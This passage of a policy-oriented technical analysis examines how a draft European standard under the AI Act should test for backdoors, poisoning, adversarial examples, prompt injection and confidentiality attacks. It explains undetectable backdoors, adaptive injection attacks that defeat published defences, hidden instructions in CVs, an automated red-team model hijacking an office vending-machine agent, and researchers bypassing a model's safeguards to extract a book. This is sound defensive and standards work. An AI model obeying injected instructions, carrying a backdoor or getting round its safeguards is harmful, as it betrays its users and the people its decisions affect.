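Both results depend on the cryptographic assumption that forging signatures or solving certain mathematical problems is infeasible. The second does not cover the deep networks in most current products, though later work has moved closer to covering them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models and to networks whose workings the trainer has deliberately scrambled. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) treats trained models as a supply-chain threat and proves undetectability under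 its own hardness assumption. A standard could therefore require tests to show that particular methods found no backdoor in a component, but could not reasonably require them to show that it contains none.

An outsider who can only plant false examples is in a weaker position than a malicious trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. An attacker can install a secret rule this way only if the model can learn it from those examples during training. A defender with the model's parameters and as many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training.

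However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that suspects nothing has none. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting that it exists. It still gives a reason to treat clauses 10.1 and 10.2 differently. Better analysis after an incident can in principle recover what an attacker did by poisoning data, but it may not recover what a malicious supplier did, so in that case more depends on how the provider chose the supplier.

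### Checking the supplier, or cleaning the model

One response to the theorem is to verify the training instead of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe schemes in which the supplier proves mathematically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, using random numbers it did not choose. The proof takes considerably more computing than honest training. The method also suits only suppliers hired just for their computing power, because a bank that hires a company for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check the training against. Most providers will therefore have to rely on contracts, audits and records of each handover.

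The 2022 paper also examines two ways to treat a suspect model. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since backdoors based on signatures can persist through it. Adding random noise to each input can mask the trigger, but only if the provider knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can also plan for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explore how to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. Their introductory example is a program that adds hours on a clock but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. All three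 answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost certainly gives the correct answer.

The same trick works against a backdoor because the model never receives the attacker's prepared input. It receives only random-looking inputs, which should not trigger the backdoor. But the user must be able to combine the answers to those inputs into an answer to the original question, as addition allows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose true answers are close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. A malicious supplier cannot break these conditions, because they depend on the true answers rather than on the model. A lender might be able to argue that repayment roughly follows a weighted sum, although it could then perhaps train a simple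 model itself. Nobody has proved anything similar for recognising faces or ranking CVs.

### What a provider can prove about a component it did not train

The ranking company can prove which file it used by recording a *checksum*, a number calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. A digital signature shows who released the file. If the supplier cooperates, the company can also obtain records of the training data and of who had access to it. A supplier of a free and open-source model usually has no duty to cooperate, so for many popular components the company will have only the checksum and the signature. None of this evidence rules out a backdoor that the supplier planted, or one that entered the supplier's data unnoticed.

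The company could depend less on any one supplier by applying partition and vote to whole components. If three models from unrelated suppliers agree on a ranking, one backdoored model cannot have changed the result. This costs three times as much to run, and the suppliers may be less independent than they look, since many language models are trained on the same public web pages.

Otherwise the provider has to show that a backdoor, if there is one, could do only limited harm. Its documentation might record that two scanners found nothing before or after adaptation, that neither would reliably find a backdoor that has no fixed trigger, and that a recruiter reads a random selection of low-ranked CVs. An authority can check all three statements. If a backdoor could injure someone before anyone could intervene, as in a surgical robot, this kind of record would be a weak argument that the remaining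 risk is acceptable under Article 9(5). The provider might have to train the component itself or do without it.

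## Adversarial examples and prompt injection

A system with clean training data and trustworthy components can still fail when somebody designs an input to defeat it. Researchers usually define resistance to such inputs in terms of distance. A model *f* is robust at an input *x*, within a radius *r*, if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *r*,

where *d* measures how far apart two inputs are. For the border cameras, *x* might be a photograph of a wanted man and *f*(*x*) the decision that he matches the watch-list. The model is robust at that photograph if no change of size *r* or less makes it miss him.

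A model that always gives the same wrong answer also meets this definition. Researchers therefore report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to *r*.

### Distance, radius and attacker

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes three common distances. L0 counts how many values changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

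The choice of distance matters. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which programs often scale to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 4/255, which a person would hardly notice, the L∞ distance is only 0.016, but the L2 distance is about 6.1. If the attacker instead changes a single number from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. A model could therefore withstand every change with an L2 distance of up to 1 and still fail on the first attack, or withstand every change with an L∞ distance of up to 4/255 and fail on the second.

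*Auto-ART* (2026) took ten image models from a public ranking based on L∞ and attacked them under L∞, L2 and L1 (which adds up all the changes). Testing under several distances found failures that testing under one distance had missed.

Choosing the radius also requires judgement. A tiny *r* excludes most attacks, while a very large one includes photographs of other people, for which the output should change.

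The definition covers every input within range, however the attacker finds it, but a test covers only the inputs the testers found. Its result therefore depends on an *attacker model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At the border, someone who had stolen the model could inspect all its parameters, someone with an account could submit photographs and read the match scores, and an ordinary traveller would learn only whether the gate opened.

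Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection. ETSI notes that adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an input designed to fool one model also fools others with a different structure or different training data. The traveller could compute a pattern using his own model and then try it at the gate.

The changes an attacker can make matter as much as what he knows. A man standing in front of a camera can change the pixels around his eyes as much as he likes, but he can't shift every pixel in the image by 4/255. A provider could therefore prove that its system is robust to tiny changes across the whole image and still learn little about how it would handle the attack it should expect.

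### Adversarial examples and evasion in the draft

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input that differs from a typical or expected one by a "small perturbation" and causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This is close to the researchers' definition, but Article 15(5) covers any input designed to make the model err, whatever the size of the perturbation.

The draft also defines *model evasion*, much more widely, as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. Several realistic attacks fit only this definition:

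- Printed glasses change a small part of the picture by a large amount, and a guard can see them.
- A whole paragraph of hidden text in a CV is a large addition to the document.
- A forged document may have no original from which to measure a perturbation.

Rotating an image counts as a small perturbation only if "small" refers to what people notice. A slightly turned photograph looks almost the same to a person, although most of its pixel values differ from the original's. ETSI lists rotation and translation (shifting the picture sideways or up and down) as an attack for which none of the usual distance measures applies.

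The heading of clause 10.3, on measures, names both adversarial attacks and model evasion. Clause 11.5, on tests, is headed "Adversarial testing", and a note in the definitions links adversarial attacks to adversarial examples. A provider could therefore argue that it must defend the cameras against printed glasses but need only test them against small perturbations. Reading clause 11.5 to cover evasion too fits the Act better, and the drafters could make this clear by adding "evasion" to its heading.

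### Adversarial training and input filters

In *adversarial training*, the provider attacks its own model while training it. For each photograph, the training program looks for a change within the chosen radius that makes the model err, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. A common search method is projected gradient descent: the program calculates which small change to the pixels would increase the model's error fastest, makes that change, pulls the picture back if it has gone beyond the radius, and repeats.

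Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. These are the results for the most robust model on each of three standard image collections:

| Images | Largest change to any value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
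|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small pictures, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100: small pictures, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet: larger pictures, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The best robust model on the leaderboard misclassifies about 38 ImageNet pictures in 100 under attack, including 21 that it gets wrong without an attack. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The listed models' measured accuracy under attack can only fall, since a stronger attack than AutoAttack might fool them on more pictures.

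Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Part of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary models have different designs, but when Bunzel compared each ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same design, the average loss was still 8.5 percentage points. A provider of border cameras would have to weigh such a loss against the number of travellers likely to attack the system, because the additional errors affect everyone.

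Providers can also filter the model's inputs instead of changing the model. Some filters transform each input before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring the photograph slightly to destroy a finely calculated pattern. Others look for suspicious inputs and could send the traveller to a guard. Attackers can design inputs to defeat either kind of filter as well as the model. For example, an attacker who knows about the blurring can search for a pattern that still works after it.

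Nasr and colleagues note that researchers regularly break published defences against adversarial examples with variants of simple, known attacks. Adversarial training has held up best. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that even with this defence, researchers can usually say only that a particular attack found no adversarial example.

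### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues wanted *certified robustness*, a guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. To classify a photograph, *g* makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

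The idea is that heavy random noise drowns out a small calculated change. Suppose *f* returns the most common answer with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B. Then no change with an L2 distance smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the answer that *g* gives. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

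If *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

In the proof, the worst-case model consistent with these probabilities has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's change and 0.64 away from the photograph. If the attacker moves the photograph 0.3 towards the boundary, the probability of the original answer falls from 0.9 to about 0.75. At 0.64 it reaches 0.5, and the two answers tie. Every other model with the same probabilities tolerates a change at least this large before a tie, so the provider can use the guarantee without knowing how *f* works.

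A certified radius of 0.64 is small. It covers changing one pixel value by 163 of the 255 possible steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than half a step per value. If the printed glasses covered 2,000 pixels (6,000 values) and changed each value by 100 steps, the distance between the altered image and the original would be about 30, or 47 times the certified radius.

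Beyond the radius, *g* may still give the same answer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee this from the two probabilities alone. The radius also doesn't show that the answer is right. The guarantee applies to *g*, not *f*, so the provider has to run the model on many noisy copies for every traveller. It can only estimate the probabilities from those copies, which leaves a small chance that the calculated radius is too large.

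Once the system is in use, a large radius is no evidence that a photograph is genuine, because the provider calculates the radius around the photograph it receives, which the attacker may already have altered. ETSI's list of attacks includes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein designed in 2020 to produce altered images with "spoofed robustness certificates".

The accuracy that Cohen and colleagues could certify on ImageNet fell quickly as the radius grew:

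| Radius (L2) | Pictures certified as correct | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Such a certificate would suit a standard because two assessors using the same model and settings would get nearly the same figure. Of the tests for attacks on AI, it comes closest to the repeatability of the cylinder test for small toy parts. But it establishes only whether small L2 changes can alter an answer, and a provider would first have to show that those are the changes an attacker would make.

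### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Distance is even less useful for language models. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that can reverse its meaning, so the output should often change too. Attackers can also make large changes, such as adding whole pages of text.

The typical attack on these models is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. The draft defines two forms. In a *direct* injection, the attacker gives the instructions straight to the system, for example by typing a request to ignore its provider's rules. The hidden text in a CV is an *indirect* injection, because it reaches the model inside a document that the system processes later.

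Researchers divide the field slightly differently from the draft. Nasr and colleagues use "jailbreak" when the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, and "prompt injection" when an outsider works against the intentions of the user. The draft would count many jailbreaks as direct prompt injections.

The attack works because a language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the document only as data. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way.

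Article 15(5) covers prompt injection as an input designed to make the model make a mistake, although the Act does not name it. Prompt injection also meets the draft's definition of model evasion.

Measures against prompt injection fit most naturally in the draft's clause 10.6, on generative models, but the testing clause has no matching heading. A provider would have to cover prompt injection under adversarial testing (clause 11.5) or red-team testing (clause 11.8). If neither clause mentions it, a provider could apply measures under 10.6 and never test them.

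### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many developers test a defence by running a fixed collection of old attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues instead used *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the originally published results, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

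The attacks follow a common loop. The attacker tries some inputs, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in several ways, including with a language model that learned from the scores, a search that repeatedly varied promising inputs, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

Two of the defences rely on careful wording. One marks trusted text and tells the model to pay particular attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. As few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection succeeded against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Many of the successful inputs presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so emphasising the user's task did not help.

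These results are strong evidence against relying on any one of the 12 defences, but they do not measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, whereas a careful provider would combine several. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not the resources needed to break it.

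Article 15(5) requires a level of security that suits the risks, so it matters how difficult an attack is. An applicant who hides text in a CV usually gets one attempt per vacancy and may never learn where the program ranked him, which makes it hard to refine the text by trial and error against the real system. But if the provider built its program on a freely available model, the applicant can test different versions on that model at home and submit only the one that works best. One person can also do this work and sell the result to thousands of others. A provider could therefore reasonably assume an adaptive attacker even when its typical attacker is an amateur.

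### Measurements from 2026

Large language models have become much harder to hijack since then. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. All the models were vulnerable, with between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. The organisers worked with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

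Developers have also automated the search for attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while those models learned to defend themselves. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective attackers of language models. If a program can now do better, thorough testing becomes cheaper for providers, but attacks also become cheaper for anyone who can build a similar program.

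OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that its models' resistance rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, and that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections. Both figures come from automated tests based on GPT-Red, the same approach OpenAI used in training. The model therefore resists a strong attacker of a familiar kind, but a new kind of attacker might succeed more often.

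Even with a very low failure rate, many attacks can succeed if enough are attempted. Suppose 8 applicants for each of 10,000 vacancies hide instructions in their CVs. If the ranking program resisted injections as well as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's test, about 170 of the 80,000 attempts would succeed. At the earlier rate, about 3,000 would.

Anthropic reports similar progress with its Opus 5 model. According to The Decoder, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

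These numbers can't be used to rank the two companies, because OpenAI averaged over single queries while Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 attempts, and the scenarios and attackers also differed. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in June 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use and showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

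Counting attacks is a poor substitute for a common test method. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a large set of successful test attacks may consist of one attack repeated with small variations. A provider that advertises resistance to 100,000 injections may therefore have tested only a few distinct kinds of attack. Training on more attacks even made some agents easier to hijack.

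The ranking company cannot simply adopt a developer's score either, because its program has different instructions and receives different documents, and adapting the model to hiring records may have changed how it responds to injections. The company needs its own test of the whole program. It can also limit what a successful injection achieves. For example, the language model could fill in a fixed form with each applicant's qualifications, and ordinary software could then calculate the ranking from the forms. Hidden text might still produce a false entry, but it could no longer get an applicant ranked first just by telling the model to do so.

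### From clause 11.5 to a test

Clause 11.5 of the draft covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. For the border cameras, this work might go as follows.

The provider first lists the attacks that someone could carry out at a border crossing, such as wearing printed glasses or make-up, or tilting their head. It can leave out changes to individual pixels if no attacker could reach the image between the camera and the model. It then decides how many volunteers to photograph, in what light, and how long the testers may spend improving each pattern. Finally, it records what the testers knew, because the same cameras will look much more secure if the testers learn only whether the gate opened than if they have the model's parameters.

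The draft's outline names no attack methods for these tests, but ETSI's report has a table of 20. Twelve require full knowledge of the model and eight require none. The table rates each technique's speed and the quality of its adversarial examples, and shows which distances it supports. The list is dated, since the techniques are from 2020 or earlier and none is a prompt injection. The report also covers tests of the machine-learning component only, not of how it works with the rest of the system.

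One of two problems ETSI addresses that any AI tester will meet is how to tell whether a result is a failure when nobody has written down the correct output for every possible input. *Metamorphic testing* solves this by checking known relations between outputs. For example, a tester can check that brightening a photograph slightly doesn't change the match, without knowing who is in it.

The other problem is deciding when to stop testing. ETSI describes measures of *neuron coverage*, which show how much of the network the tests have activated, much as code coverage shows how many lines of a program the tests have run. The analogy may be weak. ETSI's reference list includes a 2019 paper entitled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. ETSI also warns testers to make sure that the system does not recognise the test inputs and behave differently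 on them.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks more generally. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which are meant to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), some formal methods provide guarantees but cannot check every property. Statistical methods provide no guarantees, but they can explore a much wider range of inputs and find counterexamples.

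Under Part 3, an organisation describes the conditions in which the system will work and the disturbances it should withstand. It sets a threshold for each before testing, justifies the threshold in its documentation, and measures how far performance drops. The draft does not supply the thresholds. It does require tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as poor light with a tilted head, and repeated checks during use, at intervals that depend on the risk.

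Much of this suits accidental faults better than attacks. A model that fails on one in a million random disturbances of a photograph is very robust by a statistical measure, but an attacker searches for a disturbance that makes it fail.

Part 3 devotes only two sentences to measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests counting how often the model errs when an attack can change the input by up to a fixed amount, and lists the Fast Gradient Sign Method as one possible attack. This method changes the input in a single step, in the direction that increases the model's error. ETSI rates the method as fast but gives its adversarial examples the lowest quality rating, well below the slower Carlini/Wagner attack. A provider could therefore follow the ISO/IEC draft, use the weak attack and report a high score for a model that a stronger attack would easily defeat.

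*Auto-ART* includes a check that would catch some misleading results of this kind. It compares attacks that use the model's internal calculations with attacks that use only its outputs. The first kind has more information and should do at least as well, so if it does clearly worse, the tester should suspect a flaw in the attack before concluding that the model is robust.

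## Confidentiality attacks and model flaws

Confidentiality attacks can be harder to notice than attacks that poison or deceive a system, because they need not cause any wrong answers. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines them broadly to include extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information about the training data, the model's parameters or "proprietary system behaviour". That last category includes *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a provider gives a language model.

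According to a note in the draft, these attacks exploit outputs, responses or interfaces that the attacker can observe. An intruder who copies the parameters from a server commits ordinary theft, which conventional security has to prevent.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker learns | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's confidence in a record | Whether the record was in the training data | The person the record describes |
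| Model inversion | Scores for inputs that the attacker keeps adjusting | An approximation of training data, such as a face | People in the training data |
| Training-data extraction | Text or images that the model generates | Training records, exactly or nearly | People in the data, and owners of the text |
| Model extraction | Answers to many chosen inputs | The parameters, or a working copy of the model | The provider, and victims of attacks planned on the copy |
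| System-prompt leakage | The model's replies | The provider's instructions | The provider, and people affected if others exploit the instructions |

arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary of a security standard, describes model inversion as extracting sensitive training data from a model's outputs, a definition that also covers training-data extraction. Researchers usually use "inversion" for attacks that reconstruct the data from the model's scores. For example, if a police model can recognise 500 suspects by name, an attacker can start with a grey image and keep changing it to raise the score for one name until the image resembles that suspect.

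Model extraction is easiest when the model is simple. If a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 numbers plus a constant, an attacker can calculate every weight from only 21 suitable applications and their exact scores. To copy a large neural network, the attacker would instead train another model on its outputs. Rounding the scores makes both attacks harder.

The draft goes further than the Act in protecting system prompts, because the Act does not address the risk of commercial loss to the provider. A leak matters under Article 15(5) if it helps someone manipulate the system. For example, an applicant who learns that the CV-ranking program marks down gaps of more than six months might adjust his dates, so it is safest for the provider to leave out of the prompt anything that would cause harm if published.

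### Why average success misleads

Researchers test membership inference by flipping a coin to pick either a record from the training data (a member) or a similar record that the model never saw (a non-member). The attacker scores each record and calls every record above some threshold a member. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members the attacker identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members.

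Many papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random member of the training set scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because AUC is an average, a value near 0.5 can hide a serious leak. If an attacker can identify one member in a hundred with certainty and has to guess about everyone else, the AUC is only 0.505. Yet from a training set of 50,000 asylum seekers' photographs, that attacker could expose 500 people without a false positive.

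The average can also exaggerate the danger. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose training data are public. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared the retrained model with the original, which had seen none of the inserted documents. With this ideal comparison, which no real attacker has, the AUC for documents seen once was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the attack identified only 3.8 per cent of members. Refined scoring and a separate threshold for each kind of document raised this to 31.4 per cent.

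An attacker who applied the 3.8 per cent version to 10,000 documents, 100 of them members, would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members. An accusation based on this result would nearly always be wrong. *Membership inference* therefore seriously threatens an individual only when it works at very low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats performance at those rates as the practically relevant measure.

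### Pre-trained and fine-tuned models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attacker trains *reference models* on random halves of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have seen any given text. The attacker then checks whether the target model processes that text more like the reference models that have seen it or those that haven't. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 for each attack.

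When the target models were trained for one pass on an amount of data matched to their size, as is typical for large models, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.753 against a model trained for one pass on much less data. Repetition also made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Banaei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they inserted the same paper several times. The attack began to identify most members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight copies.

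Most providers of high-risk systems will fine-tune an existing language model, and attacks on fine-tuned models work much better. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which can predict many missing words at once, and reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 by comparing each model with its version from before fine-tuning. Without that version, the AUCs fell to 0.609 and 0.638. When a company fine-tunes a freely available model, any attacker can get the original version needed for this comparison.

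Attackers may not need to design a membership inference attack themselves, because a classifier can learn one. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained on a range of fine-tuned models to recognise which texts were in a model's training data. It reached an AUC of 0.908 on models it was not trained on.

### What attackers can extract

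A model has *memorised* a text if it gives the text an unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Being able to produce the text isn't enough, since a good model can also complete some sentences that weren't in the data.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages from later entries. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, which is the test's false-positive rate. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

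Memorised text may still be out of an attacker's reach. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has probability *p* of extracting a passage, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, the model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. Limiting queries therefore helps against extraction, but it helps less against membership inference, for which Jun and No needed only three runs of a model per text.

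The safeguards in commercial products don't always prevent extraction either. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the first Harry Potter book on request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. Most experiments with other books yielded 10 per cent or less. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the training data probably contain many copies and quotations of it, whereas a job applicant's record may appear only once.

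A provider has to test for extraction and membership inference separately. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the one defence against these attacks with a general guarantee, which holds whatever method the attacker uses. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

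Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, one training example can change the probability of any result only slightly. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is an allowance for failure, usually close to zero. Developers typically achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose *D* contains a certain woman's record and *D*′ does not. Let *S* be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to call her a member. The probability on the left is then his true-positive rate and the one on the right is his false-positive rate, so

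true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

For ε = 1 and δ near zero, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can identify at most about 2.7 per cent of members. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Most members identified at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | No useful limit | 15% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

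The guarantee applies to each training example separately, so it is weaker for a person who appears in several. If the training data include five photographs of the same woman, the inequality applies five times, and ε = 1 for each photograph becomes ε = 5 for her. The provider can avoid this by counting all her photographs as one example, but that requires more noise. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts that many records share, protect a system prompt or stop someone from copying the model.

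The main drawback of differential privacy is lower accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports four usefulness scores for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They ranged from 0.87 to 0.995 without privacy and from 0.79 to 0.96 at ε = 3. The scores of a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, fell much further, from a range of 0.80–0.99 to 0.44–0.77. Weakening the guarantee from ε = 3 to ε = 8 raised none of Gemma's scores by more than about 0.02, so a provider that has already accepted the loss of accuracy may gain little from the weaker guarantee.

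If the provider fine-tunes privately but starts from an ordinary model, the original training data remain exposed. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that this model's average scores for factual accuracy on three sets of topics were 43.2, 39.5 and 22.0 per cent. Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 51.9, 50.4 and 26.6 per cent, though private training may not explain the whole difference.

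Some applications work only with values of ε so large that they guarantee almost no privacy. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that a system uses to choose documents for a language model. In one set-up, accuracy fell from 55.5 per cent to 39.4 per cent at ε = 1 and about 40 per cent at ε = 10, both below the baseline of roughly 46 per cent. At ε = 100, it was above 50 per cent.

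In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) noted that developers often choose a large ε to keep their models useful. They also found that the attacks of the time revealed far less than the guarantees allowed. A provider with ε = 8 could fairly cite this gap, but its case would then depend on the attacks tried so far rather than on a proof.

An assessor can use attacks to check a claimed ε, although a failed attack does not prove the claim. As *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the assessor trains the model repeatedly with and without a chosen record and measures how often an attack can tell the difference. If the attack reliably identified 10 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, ε would have to be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A claim of ε = 1 would then be false, perhaps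 because of a programming error.

The pair (ε, δ) can also make a method look weaker than it is, because methods with the same pair can allow different error rates. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting the whole trade-off between true and false positives.

### Clauses 10.4 and 11.6

Clause 10.4 of the draft covers measures against confidentiality attacks in about three pages. To prevent such attacks on the ranking program, the company could delete duplicates and names from the hiring records before training. It could detect attacks by looking for accounts that send long runs of similar queries, and respond by suspending those accounts. To resolve a leak, it could retrain the program without the exposed records, and to limit further damage, it could stop showing users the probabilities behind each answer.

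Clause 11.6, on testing, is at most a page long and, unlike clause 11.5, has no subheading on what the attacker knows. Jun and No's results with and without the earlier model show that this knowledge matters just as much for confidentiality. If clause 11.6 does not specify what the attacker knows, a provider could test against an attacker who has never downloaded the public model and report a reassuring result.

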